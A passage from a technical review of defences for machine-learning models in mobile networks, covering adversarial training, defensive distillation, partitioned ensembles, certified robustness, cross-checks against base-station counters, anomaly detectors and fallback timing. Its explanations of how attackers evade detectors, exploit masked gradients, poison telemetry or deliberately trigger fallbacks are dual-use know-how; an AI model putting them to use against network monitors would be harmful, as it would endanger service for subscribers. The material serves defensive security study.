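Some models may never learn from subscribers. The power allocation design that Apruzzese and colleagues attacked trains entirely on simulated data, so false positions could mislead it at decision time but could not change what it had learned. An operator could freeze other models in the same way, but a frozen model may serve some sites badly, since Gao and colleagues found that channel-report models performed worse on unfamiliar data. Freezing also doesn't remove a backdoor that was in the model when the supplier shipped it. With no later training to weaken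 it, the backdoor stays at every site until someone replaces the model.

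## Can the models be hardened within the network's limits?

An operator that cannot keep every false value out of a model's inputs or training data can try to make the model less sensitive to them, which is known as hardening. Hardening can reduce accuracy on ordinary traffic and add computation, energy use and delay. Extra computation is easiest to accommodate in training, which runs offline, often with hours to spare. In live operation, a defence that runs the model many times per decision may miss the deadline even if each run is fast.

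### Adversarial training

The most common method is to attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked inputs. In its full form, adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input with correct answer y, L for the error and Δ for the set of changes the defender expects. The inner maximum is an attack that searches Δ for the most harmful change. The outer minimum then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error that this change causes. Each adjustment needs a fresh attack, which is why Raff and colleagues put the extra computation at 100 to over 1,000 times.

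A version that needs less computation prepares the attacks once and adds them to the training data. For the spectrogram detector, Gajjar and colleagues attacked each of 1,500 training spectrograms at seven strengths, from ε = 0.02 to 0.5. The 10,500 attacked copies made the training set eight times its original size. If each attack took the 4 seconds they measured for a large surrogate, preparing them all would take about 12 hours. Hardening doesn't slow the live loop, because the hardened model is the same size as the original.

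That advantage is limited because an operator that retrains a model on new data has to harden it again each time, and one that retrains separately at every site has to repeat the hardening at each one. Hardened models may also need to be larger to stay accurate. Consistent with this, Atli concedes that the small models in a base station may be less robust than larger ones. A larger model would add delay to every decision.

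The O-RAN Alliance's security group suggests adversarial training as a defence against evasion, according to *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025). Several teams have tried it on xApps. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) describes one scheme, RADAR, that combines retraining with input cleaning, but it protects only a single xApp for allocating radio resources.

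How much accuracy hardening sacrifices depends on how the defender mixes attacked and ordinary examples. Zhai and colleagues hardened their simulated channel-report system against a pilot attack they had designed. Training against a fixed attacker reduced the error under attack by about 1.3 decibels, or roughly a quarter. Letting the attacker adapt as the system learned reduced it by 4.72 decibels, or about two thirds. A defence trained on an older attack may therefore give much less protection than its test results suggest.

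Compared with training only on attacked channels, giving undisturbed channels half the weight in the training loss cut the error on undisturbed channels by about half. The data rate under attack also rose slightly, from 2.45 to 2.57 bits per second per hertz, so in this case the undisturbed examples did not weaken the defence.

In the simulation without a direct path from the attacker to the phone, hardening halved the error under an attack as strong as the pilots, from −6.32 to −9.44 decibels, and raised the error on undisturbed channels by only about 3 percent. Hardening raised that error least in this setting, but protection was also least needed here, because the attack had barely reduced the data rate.

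#### What hardening cannot do about a lying phone

Most adversarial training limits the perturbation set Δ to small changes around each input. To cover a subscriber who falsifies her own reports, Δ must include every value a phone can report. The channel quality indicator, for example, has 16 possible values. A model that gives the same answer for all 16 is robust to false reports, but it no longer uses the indicator, so it will choose worse transmission rates for honest phones.

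Training can still reach a compromise when several inputs carry the same information. A predictor that reads the last 30 channel reports could learn to rely less on any single one, so one false report a minute would do less damage. It would also react more slowly when a phone turned a corner and its signal dropped. If all the evidence comes from the phone, training cannot teach the model to detect consistently false reports, because a phone accurately reporting poor reception would send the same numbers.

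### Defensive distillation

Distillation first trains a teacher model on the training data, then trains a student model mainly to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Engineers normally use it to transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one. When they use it as a defence, the two models have the same architecture, and the aim is to make the student's output change more smoothly as its input changes.

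The method depends on a setting called the temperature. A classifier computes a score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the scores for "interference" and "clean channel" are 8 and 2. At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.8 and 0.2 percent. At T = 20, they are 57 and 43 percent. The higher temperature makes the teacher show how close the second answer came, which tells the student more than a bare label would.

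Chiejina and colleagues trained the teacher at a high temperature, then trained the student with 90 percent of the weight on the teacher's probabilities and 10 percent on the true labels. This adds one round of training, but the student runs as fast as the original model.

The defence worked well in these tests. After the one-step and five-step attacks, the distilled spectrogram detector had 96 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for the original on clean data. The distilled measurement detector reached 98.3 percent, compared with 97.9 percent for the original on clean data. In the live test, throughput was about the same as without an attack.

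An attacked model that does slightly better than an unattacked one may be robust, or the attack may have failed for some other reason. Distillation can make an attack fail without making the model robust. In the original method, the student trains at a high temperature and then runs at T = 1. The student needs scores of 160 and 40 to give the probabilities in the example above at T = 20. At T = 1, those scores give the second answer a probability of about 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero in single precision. An attack that follows the slope of these probabilities then fails because the slope is zero, although the boundary between the two answers may be as close to the input as before.

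Saini and colleagues found that the same problem made the results of the first attacks on neural receivers misleading. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated distillation on image classifiers with an attack that uses the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Chiejina and colleagues say they did not try that attack. They also do not make clear whether the attacker computed new changes on the distilled model or reused changes designed for the original. If the attacker reused them, the test shows only that changes designed for the original model no longer work on the distilled one.

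### Two studies with opposite rankings

Chiejina and colleagues conclude that distillation protects the interference detector better than adversarial training does. Gajjar and colleagues report the reverse ranking and say that their attack defeats both defenses. The two teams tested different attackers and different versions of adversarial training.

| | Chiejina and colleagues | Gajjar and colleagues |
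|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The whole model | Only the inputs and decisions she observes |
| Where her gradient comes from | The victim's model | A surrogate (DenseNet) |
| Largest change allowed | 0.1 per input value | 0.5 per pixel |
| Adversarial training data | Attacks at ε = 0.02 only | Attacks at seven strengths up to ε = 0.5 |
| Result for distillation | 96 and 98.3% accuracy under attack | Attack needs 0.05 more average change per pixel |
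| Result for adversarial training | Little gain for spectrograms, some for measurements | Attack needs 0.16 more average change per pixel |

The training data probably explain most of the disagreement about adversarial training. In the earlier study, the model was trained on attacks at ε = 0.02 and then tested on attacks up to five times as strong. This made adversarial training a weak baseline, so the study gives little reason to prefer distillation. Its abstract places the comparison under the controller's strict time limits, but those limits favour neither method because both leave the model's size unchanged.

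The results for distillation conflict less than they seem to. The attack by Gajjar and colleagues needed an average change of 0.35 per pixel to reduce the adversarially trained detector to 50 percent accuracy. Subtracting the published gaps gives about 0.24 for the distilled detector and 0.19 for the undefended one. All three are well above the maximum of 0.1 in the earlier study, so distillation could withstand every attack in that study and still fail against this one.

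Neither team tested the distilled model against a strong white-box attack with a small perturbation budget, which would settle the matter, but there is some indirect evidence of the likely result. Gajjar and colleagues believe their attack succeeded because the surrogate had learned the victim's decision boundary. The surrogate is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so the attacker can rely on it even if distillation has flattened the victim's gradient. When an attacker with less access to a model does better than one with full access, researchers usually suspect that the defence is hiding the gradient instead of moving the boundary. That suspicion is only partly justified here, because the attacker with less access was also allowed larger changes.

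For an operator, adversarial training at a range of strengths is the better supported of the two defenses. It raised the average change that the attacker needed by about four fifths, from 0.19 to 0.35, without adding overhead in the live loop. The real gain may be smaller, because the defenders made their training attacks with DenseNet, the same surrogate that the attacker used. An attacker who used a different network would present the detector with changes it had not seen in training.

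Hardening can force an intruder who alters the picture in the database to make changes that are easier to detect, but it cannot stop one who overwrites the whole picture.

The power-saving rApp gave similar results. Adversarial training was better overall at preventing the specific wrong action that the attacker wanted. Distillation did better against small changes, but its results varied when the changes were larger. An operator of a slow application does not need to choose between them on speed, and could also use defences that need more computation because they run several models.

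The earlier study suggests that shrinking a detector's input could also harden it. Chiejina and colleagues found that attacks had more effect on spectrograms than on measurements, and attribute this to input size. A spectrogram has 16,384 pixels and the measurement input has 60 values, so a small change to every value can add up to much more in a spectrogram. The gap was modest at ε = 0.1, where both undefended models failed almost completely. Still, a model with fewer inputs gives an intruder fewer values to alter, and in this case it also ran nearly 20 times faster.

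### Ensembles and the energy bill

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, for example by majority vote. If the models have different weaknesses, a change to the input that fools one may not fool most of them. But attacks often transfer between models trained on the same data, which limits the benefit. Ensembles protect better against poisoning, where the defender can train each model on different data.

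Deep Partition Aggregation guarantees that a decision will withstand a calculated number of poisoned records. A fixed function assigns each training record to one of k groups based only on its content, and the operator trains one model on each group. A poisoned record can then corrupt only the model trained on its group. Suppose 15 models vote 12 to 3 to keep a cell on. An attacker has to corrupt five of them to reverse the decision, because corrupting four only narrows the vote to 8 to 7. The decision is therefore guaranteed to withstand four poisoned records, whatever they contain.

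Losada and colleagues measured how much accuracy the method loses and how much energy it uses. They used ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. An attacker had altered between 5 and 40 percent of the data so that the classifier would misclassify certain images.

With 15 groups, accuracy stayed at around 80 percent. The attack made the classifier get under 1 percent of targeted images wrong until the attacker poisoned more than 15 percent of the data, and 28 percent wrong when she poisoned 40 percent. With 500 groups, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent because each group held only 100 of the 50,000 training photographs, or about ten per category, which is too few to train an accurate classifier.

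The run with 500 groups used over 200 watt-hours more than the run with 15, an increase of more than 10 percent. These figures imply that the smaller run used about 2 kilowatt-hours, which costs well under a euro in most places. The share of poisoned data made no clear difference to energy use, as one would expect, since the method trains on altered records the same way as on any others.

Losada and colleagues compare two sizes of the same defence but give no energy figure for a single undefended model, so we can't tell from their numbers how much energy the defence itself adds. In principle, splitting the data adds little training work, because each photograph still goes to just one model. The extra energy probably comes from the overhead of starting and running hundreds of separate trainings. The amount would matter more if an operator retrained a model at each of 10,000 sites every week,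 which would use 20 megawatt-hours a week at 2 kilowatt-hours per retraining.

The loss of accuracy looks more serious than the energy use. A single ResNet-32 normally gets more than 90 percent of CIFAR-10 right, so using 15 groups lowers accuracy by about 12 percentage points. By the formula of Raff and colleagues, if all errors count equally, a loss of that size is worthwhile only if the operator expects the poison to otherwise cause wrong answers on about 13 percent of inputs, which would be a very successful attack.

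With 15 models, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed safe against at most seven poisoned records. The experiment poisoned 2,500, or 5 percent of its 50,000 training photographs, which is enough to put poison in every group. The low error rates therefore show only how the method performed against one attack, and a different attack might do better.

#### From photographs to network data

CIFAR-10 makes the results easy to compare with other research, but each photograph is a separate record, while telemetry records can overlap, and this affects the guarantee. A channel predictor that learns from overlapping sequences of 30 past reports would have one false report in about 30 of its training records. If the method assigned these records to groups by their content, that report could enter the training data of up to 30 models.

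An operator could fix this by assigning all records from one phone to the same group. An attacker with ten phones would then corrupt at most ten models, and any decision that won by more than 20 votes would be safe. This works only for models that learn from individual phones. A load forecaster trained on totals for each cell would need its data grouped by cell or day instead, and a few phones could still poison every day on which they were active. Since a forecaster returns a number, the operator would take the median forecast instead of a vote. With 15 forecasters, an attacker who controls seven cannot push the median outside the range of the other eight.

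The ensemble needs more computation in the live loop because it runs every model for each decision. The table estimates the resulting time for the interference detector from the step times that Chiejina and colleagues measured, assuming that the models run one after another.

| Models per decision | Spectrogram version | Measurement version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes adversarial training and distillation) | 546 ms | 56 ms |
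| 15 | 1,162 ms | 89 ms |
| 500 | 22.5 s | 1,228 ms |

With a one-second limit, 15 models take too long in the spectrogram version but finish well within the limit in the measurement version. More processors would shorten the times but add hardware and energy use at the controller. Losada and colleagues did not study deadlines, but they warn that training and running several models makes deadlines hard to meet and that few defences respond quickly enough.

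They also suggest that a defence's power consumption could reveal its presence, letting an attacker switch methods or try to drive up the energy bill. This seems a minor concern for now, because the attacker would need to measure the power use of the server running the defence.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a given decision. One example is Atli's idea of certifying handover decisions against changes of up to 2 dB in signal strength. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

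Suppose the network hands a phone over to a neighbouring cell when that cell's signal is more than 3 dB stronger than the current cell's. The phone reports −95 dBm for its current cell and −89 dBm for the neighbour, where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal. The gap is 6 dB, so the network orders a handover. An attacker who can change each reading by up to 2 dB can raise the first to −93 dBm and lower the second to −91 dBm. This shrinks the gap to 2 dB and prevents the handover, so the decision cannot be certified as robust to changes of that size.

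If the neighbour's reading is −84 dBm, the gap is 11 dB. The worst the attacker can do is reduce it to 7 dB, which is still above the threshold, so the handover is certified. In general, if the gap is g, the decision is certified when

|g − 3| > 4,

that is, when the gap is above 7 dB or below −1 dB.

Every phone that moves from one cell to another must pass through the uncertified range between those values, since the handover happens at 3 dB. An operator that insisted on a certificate would have to wait until the gap reached 7 dB. If the gap grew by 1 dB a second, the phone would stay on a fading signal for four seconds longer, and some calls might drop. The operator could instead act on uncertified decisions as usual but treat the missing certificate as a warning, for example by asking for a second measurement.

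A 2 dB limit suits an attacker who disturbs other people's readings by radio or edits them slightly to avoid notice. It does not cover a subscriber who reports −140 dBm for a cell she receives well. A certificate shows only that an attacker within the limit cannot change a decision, not that the decision is correct.

#### Certifying a neural network

Certifying the handover rule takes one subtraction. Certifying a neural network is harder because a verifier has to track how far each internal value can move through many layers, and small overestimates at each layer build up. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes how exact methods gave way to faster ones that work with bounds, which handle networks of moderate depth but not models with billions of parameters. It therefore helps that models used in telecommunication networks, such as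 the interference detectors, are small.

An operator could run such a verifier on recorded traffic before deployment to learn what share of decisions it can certify. This adds no computation or delay to the live loop. Certifying each decision live would add delay, but with the simplest bounds it needs only about as much computation as two extra runs of the model.

Randomised smoothing works on any classifier, even one that a verifier cannot handle. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most frequent answer. A small change to the original shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. For a model with two possible answers, the certified radius is

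R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p a cautious estimate of the majority's true share, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. A larger σ gives a larger radius, but it also blurs the details that the model needs to be accurate.

The estimate p depends on the number of copies. By Chiejina and colleagues' timings, the spectrogram detector can run 11 times within a second. Even if all 11 runs agree, the defender can be 99.9 percent confident that the true share is above only 53 percent, which gives a radius of less than a tenth of σ. The measurement detector can run about 400 times. If all those runs agree, the share is above 98 percent at the same confidence, and the radius is 2.1σ.

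This radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs. With σ = 0.25, an attacker who changed all 60 measurements equally could change each by less than 0.07 within the radius, compared with 0.1 in the published attack. On a spectrogram, a similar radius spread over 16,384 pixels would allow a change of about 0.004 per pixel. Smoothing could therefore give the measurement detector a useful guarantee within its deadline, if the detector remained accurate under that much noise. It would give the spectrogram detector almost no guarantee, however fast the hardware.

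*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* adds noise only within a subspace of the features. A similar restriction would suit models that subscribers influence through a few features, because the operator would not have to add noise to values that only the network can set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness* (2026) tries to save time by computing the time-consuming certificates less often while keeping a statistical guarantee. That guarantee no longer covers each certified input separately, which is a weakness against an attacker who can choose which inputs to attack.

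None of these certificates covers a model that controls the network continuously. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (2025) explains that each decision of such a model affects its next input, so the work of verifying it grows exponentially with the number of steps. A controller that can raise, lower or keep a cell's power has 59,049 possible sequences of actions over ten steps, which take five seconds for an xApp that decides every half second. Faster verification techniques give up soundness, so they may approve a controller that can still reach an unsafe state.

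## What protects the network when a model is fooled?

Hardening a model reduces the number of inputs that fool it, but some will still succeed, and training can't help when a false report looks exactly like an honest one. An operator can also limit how a wrong output affects subscribers by checking the model's inputs against other measurements, restricting the settings it may change, and switching to a simpler rule when something looks wrong.

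### Advice written for online models

The usual advice to a company that offers a model online is to limit how many queries each user may send, return answers without confidence scores, and watch for long runs of similar inputs. These measures slow down an attacker who learns from the model's answers.

Of the advice to limit queries, hide scores and monitor for attacks, only monitoring applies at a closed base station. The nearest thing to a query is a phone's measurement report, and a base station that limited those would miss handovers. The base station never sends scores, so it has none to hide. A subscriber can see how decisions affect her own phone, which is why *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes phones as having "decisions-based query access", but hiding scores would not change that. The operator has to monitor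 the measurement reports instead of queries.

The advice is more relevant in O-RAN, because Gajjar and colleagues assume that an attacker can get telemetry or model outputs through "legitimate or leaked API access". Restricting who may read a model's outputs makes it harder to train a surrogate. Limiting how fast they can be read would achieve little, because reading two records a second is normal for an xApp. Hiding the model's decisions may not be enough either, because in the test network of Chiejina and colleagues, an application could often have inferred the detector's decision from the transmission rate in the telemetry.

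### Checking reports against the base station's own figures

Al-Eryani divides a network's measurements into those that come from phones and those that the base station computes itself, such as the share of radio capacity in use. A subscriber can raise the base station's measurements by using the network but cannot forge them. In practice, some measurements fall between the two groups because the base station takes them from a signal that the phone controls.

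| Quantity | Source | What a modified phone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength, channel quality, position | The phone's reports | Report any value the protocol allows |
| Strength and arrival time of the phone's own signal | Base station's measurement | Transmit more weakly or at a shifted time |
| Capacity in use, bytes carried, connected phones | Base station's counters | Add real traffic or real phones |

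Suppose a phone reports very poor reception while the base station receives a strong signal from it. Distance and walls weaken signals in both directions by roughly the same amount, so a large gap is suspicious. But a phone that is reporting accurately would show the same gap if it were near a source of interference. The base station could reasonably ask for another measurement, or ignore the report in decisions that affect other people, but it should not disconnect the customer.

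A base station can roughly check a phone's claimed position against the arrival time of its signal. With the 15 kHz frequency spacing that 5G uses in its lower bands, the base station corrects a phone's timing in steps that correspond to about 78 metres of distance. This could expose the crude form of the attack on power allocation, in which a phone claims to be much further away than it is. It would miss a false position at the right distance, or a phone that also delays its signal. The check adds little work because the base station needs the timing anyway.

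An operator can check a cell's reports against those of its neighbours, since every handover is recorded both where the phone departs and where it arrives. If a cell reports a light load while its neighbours record hundreds of handovers into it, the discrepancy is worth investigating. The autoencoder built against APATE learned such relations from data, but an operator can write the obvious ones as rules.

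All such comparisons depend on having enough measurements whose values subscribers cannot set. Al-Eryani (2026) finds that when too many of a monitor's measurements come from untrusted devices, the monitor cannot guarantee safety without sometimes interrupting a model that is doing no harm.

The equipment determines who can install the checks. Liang and Zhang (2026) note in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* that vendors lock the learned functions in traditional equipment into their own hardware, where operators can hardly intervene, while O-RAN lets operators run their own monitoring applications. With closed equipment, the vendor has to build any check that runs within milliseconds, but the operator can still check slow functions, such as energy saving, using the counters that the base station sends to the maintenance system.

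### An energy-saving model that may switch off a cell

*KPI Poisoning* rates the severity of falsified measurements as high for only two of six uses of the near-real-time controller, traffic steering and energy saving. If the controller wrongly switches off a group of cells, it disconnects many phones or at least forces needless handovers.

The following numbers are invented. The poisoned forecaster from the ten-phone example predicts an evening load of 33 megabits per second in a cell that will need 50. The cell adds capacity in an area that a larger coverage cell also serves. The coverage cell can carry 100 megabits per second and is carrying 45. The network may switch the smaller cell off when its forecast load is below 40. Before acting on the forecast, the operator's software checks two counters. The smaller cell's measured load must have stayed below 40 for the past half hour, and the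 coverage cell's load must stay at or below 80 after it takes over the users.

| Step | Busy evening | Lull before a concert ends |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast below 40? | 33, yes | 33, yes |
| Measured load below 40 for half an hour? | 50, no | 30, yes |
| Coverage cell at or below 80 afterwards? | 95, no | 75, yes |
| Action | Cell stays on | Cell lowers its power over ten minutes, then switches off |
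| Coverage cell above 80 later? | – | Demand reaches 120, so the cell restarts and stays on for two hours |

On the busy evening, the checks limit the harm from the fooled model to a few minutes of slow service instead of a lasting outage. Both checks pass before the end of the concert because the cell really is quiet, and the mistake shows only when the crowd arrives. The coverage cell then receives demand for 120 megabits per second but can carry only 100, so people get about five sixths of what they ask for until the other cell is back.

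The half-hour wait uses extra energy every night, even when there is no attack. If a sleeping cell saves 500 watts, the wait uses an extra 0.25 kilowatt-hours per cell per night, or 2.5 megawatt-hours across 10,000 cells. For a cell that would otherwise sleep for five hours, that is a tenth of the saving.

The checks also need to read the counters through a separate path from the model's. The rApp that Gajjar and colleagues attacked was reading altered load figures from a database. A check that used the same database would have allowed the rApp's action, but reading the figures directly from the base station would have blocked it. Finally, no forecast should be able to switch off the coverage cell, because no other cell would be left to serve its users.

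### Limiting how far and how fast a setting moves

Limiting the size and frequency of a model's changes helps protect the network even if nobody notices the attack. Suppose a model may move a handover threshold by at most 0.5 dB at a time and must then wait 15 minutes before moving it again. Moving it by 3 dB takes six steps and at least 75 minutes, during which the operator can see dropped calls rising.

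The wait between changes should be longer than the network takes to show the effect of a change. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) calculates this wait for software agents that adjust capacity quotas on a base station. The agents act every 5 seconds, observation adds about a second, and applying a new quota takes a median of 264.7 milliseconds. The whole loop takes an estimated 7 seconds, so the minimum wait is 8 seconds. With a shorter wait, an agent could correct a setting twice for the same problem. The rule is meant to keep competing agents from disrupting the network, but it would also limit a malicious agent to 450 changes an hour.

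A limit on how fast a setting can change does not stop the slow drift that Riggio describes, in which an rApp nudges thresholds in one direction for weeks. Stopping that drift also requires a fixed range, for example keeping a handover threshold between 1 and 5 dB.

Both limits slow the network's response to real events. A threshold that moves 0.5 dB every 15 minutes is nearly useless when a stadium empties. For energy saving, an easy compromise is to be slow to switch a cell off and quick to switch it on, because wrongly leaving a cell on does much less harm than wrongly switching it off. Traffic steering has no safe direction to favor, because moving users out of one cell always adds load to another.

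*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) adds two responses for a checking layer between the model and the network. The layer can delay an action that is only temporarily unsuitable, such as saving energy during a traffic peak. It can also reject an irreversible action that threatens service if it finds no safe alternative in time. Generating, checking and carrying out a decision must all fit within the control loop's nominal time, so the check gets only a fraction of it.

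### Can a detector catch altered data in time?

Rules cover only the relations someone thought to write down. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags the rest. This may catch more than rules do, but it also produces false alarms. Researchers published several detectors for O-RAN in 2025.

A group at the University of Surrey trained a neural network to detect falsified data in sequences of six measurements per phone, including throughput, packets and capacity used, from an emulated network with 50 phones. The attacker replaced some phones' values with random ones from a distribution scaled up by 20 to 50 percent. In *KPI Poisoning*, the first version of the work, detection improved with larger changes and longer sequences. For *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, the group built the detector into an xApp that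 checks each report before other applications can read it.

In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter language model, without further training, on the signalling messages between phones and the network. Their attacker is a malicious xApp that replaces letters in the stored messages with look-alikes from other alphabets.

*Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) combines anomaly detection with an ensemble and checks based on the model's gradient. On an open-source testbed, the paper's malicious xApp altered performance measurements in real time to mislead a detection xApp.

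| Defence | Success | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KPI Poisoning* | 62 to 99% of altered data detected | More when the changes are small | 40 to 50 ms |
| *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* | 98.0 to 99.4% of altered records detected | 0.01 to 0.02% of normal records | 0.15 ms per record; 74 ms for 500 phones |
| Dayaratne and colleagues | F1 score of 0.087 to 0.319 | Many (see below) | 30 to 70 ms per message |
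| Kakani and colleagues | Accuracy under attack up from 16 to as much as 84%, and from about 10 to 93% | Part of the accuracy figure | "Promptly" |

All the measured times fit within a one-second loop, but they grow with the number of phones. At 0.15 ms per record, the Surrey detector would need a full second to check about 6,700 phones one after another, and it could check fewer than 70 in a 10-millisecond loop. A version using a faster type of network took 0.05 ms per record but raised somewhat more false alarms. The group's design lets the most time-critical applications skip the check and read raw data, so the check does not protect the loops with the least time to correct a mistake.

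With 500 phones reporting every second, even a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent produces 180 false alarms an hour. Dropping a flagged record loses a second of data, which nobody will notice, but blocking the base station that sent it each time would soon block the operator's own network. The Surrey design drops every suspicious record but blocks the source only when the deviation is large, which seems the right approach.

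The results are probably optimistic. The attacker did not try to avoid detection, the training and test data contained the same kind of manipulation, and the emulator left out radio effects such as fading, which would make genuine data less regular. The group acknowledges that the detector may miss slow, stealthy changes. The detector also relies on a trustworthy controller and checks data as it arrives, so it would miss a malicious xApp that edited records in the shared database afterwards.

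The language model's problem is accuracy. It was tested on 1,016 messages, including 20 attacks, most of which the researchers had added themselves. Its best F1 score implies about 85 false alarms among the 996 normal messages if it caught all 20 attacks, or about 33 if it caught half. An existing autoencoder had an F1 score above 0.75 with most settings on unaltered messages, but it crashed at the first message with a swapped letter.

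Dayaratne and colleagues present the language model's ability to keep running as its main advantage, but a much simpler fix seems available. The standards define the message names, so any name not on the list is either an error or tampering, and a lookup would flag it in microseconds. The language model might still help with manipulations that use only valid names, which the experiment did not test. Speed is also a concern. At 0.07 seconds per message on a data-centre processor, the model handles about 14 messages a second one at a time, though running several in parallel would raise that number.

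In the tests by Kakani and colleagues, the detection xApp was 92 percent accurate before the attacks. In the best cases, the defence raised accuracy above that level under one attack and left about twice as many errors as before under the other. Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms, so these figures do not show how often the defence would disrupt a network that is not under attack.

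### How late can a fallback come?

When a check fails or a detector raises an alarm, the network can switch to a method that doesn't use a learned model. 3GPP's Release 19 work on learned radio functions includes such a fallback, but Kumar (2026) points out in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* that this work sets no limit on how long the switch may take.

The paper tests why this matters in a simplified simulation of one cell, where conditions change just as a new learned controller takes over from a trusted one. It measured how far service fell short of its target over time for 150 controllers of widely varying quality. With no correction, the average shortfall was 47.0. Returning to the trusted controller once performance crossed a threshold reduced it to 20.5, but if the command arrived five control steps late, the shortfall was 46.3, almost the same as with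 no correction. A gentler method blended the two controllers and reduced the new one's share when the cell drifted from its target. Its shortfall was 7.6 without delay, 35.0 with five steps of delay and 44.4 with forty.

A control step has no fixed duration in this simulation, so the results do not translate into milliseconds. The controllers were also poor rather than under attack. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a correction that starts early and grows keeps some of its value when delayed, while an all-or-nothing switch loses its value quickly.

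Detection uses up the same time. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) compares live results with the predictions of a digital twin, a running simulation of the network, and falls back when the smoothed error exceeds a threshold h. If the error suddenly rises to a constant m above h, the alarm comes after

t = ⌈ln(1 − h/m) / ln β⌉

steps, where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the past gets. With β = 0.9, an error twice the threshold takes 7 steps to detect, and one only 10 percent above it takes 23. An error below the threshold never triggers the alarm. Raising β to 0.99 suppresses more false alarms, but the first case then takes 69 steps.

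In that design, the network falls back to the action that has produced the best result so far. This needs no model, but it relies on past measurements. A setting that did well on a quiet night may be wrong at rush hour, and if someone falsified the results while a bad setting was active, the system could store that setting as the safe one. A fixed rule that an engineer wrote and tested does not have this weakness, but it may still use the same false reports as the model. For example, a handover rule that compares signal strengths is just as vulnerable to a phone that reports false values. For energy saving, a timetable that keeps every cell on from six in the morning to midnight uses no data that an attacker can change.

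The fallback command also needs protection. Kumar's 2026 paper considers sending it through a lower protocol layer to save time, but 3GPP's integrity protection does not cover those layers, so the command would need its own. A forged fallback command would only deprive the network of the model's benefit, while a forged command to switch models could select a bad one. Blocking a genuine command can do as much harm as forging one, so the paper recommends that each node be able to fall back on its own after a timeout. When a phone compresses channel reports and the base station restores them, both have to change together, or the base station will receive data it cannot read.

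### When the attacker wants the fallback

An attacker who cannot fool the model for long may instead trigger the safety monitor on purpose, so that the network switches to its fallback. Al-Eryani accepts that a monitor can keep the network safe and still let an attacker decide when it stops using the model. The attacker gains more when the fallback performs much worse than the model.

An attack that keeps a cell from sleeping to save energy does little harm. Suppose a cell carries 30 megabits per second at night and sleeps for five hours. Four phones that each download at 2.5 megabits per second would raise the load to 40 and keep the cell awake. They would use about 22 gigabytes of data to waste 2.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs the operator less than a euro. For learned link adaptation, if Ericsson's claim of up to 20 percent more downlink throughput is right, an attack that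 forces the network back to the older method would reduce throughput by at most about a sixth.

Traffic steering is a harder case. In the simulation by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the learned xApp's coverage rate was 54 percent higher than the simple rule's, so falling back to the rule gives up about 35 percent of the coverage rate. That is better than the 48 percent lost to an attacker who edited the xApp's inputs. But an attacker who disturbed phones' measurements from outside reduced the coverage rate by only 13 to 25 percent, so falling back would hurt subscribers more than that attack did.

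False alarms shift the balance further. Let q be the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack, a the loss from an attack that the operator ignores, and f the loss from falling back. Keeping the model costs qa on average, and falling back costs f, so the operator should fall back only when

q > f/a.

Against an attacker who edits inputs, the operator should act only when the probability of an attack is above 73 percent. A single alarm from a detector that raises 180 false ones an hour leaves the probability far below that, so the operator should wait for repeated alarms about the same source. For a model that may switch off a cell, f is a few cents of electricity and a is the cost of an outage, so one doubtful reading is enough to justify keeping the cell on.

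The operator also has to decide how long a fallback lasts. If the model returns after a minute, an attacker can make the network switch back and forth, which disturbs service more than using either method alone. If the model stays off for a day, one successful trigger a day is enough to keep it off. Limiting the fallback to the affected cell forces the attacker to repeat the attack at every site. Lengthening the wait after each new alarm would stop the switching without keeping a cell on the fallback for long after a single false alarm.
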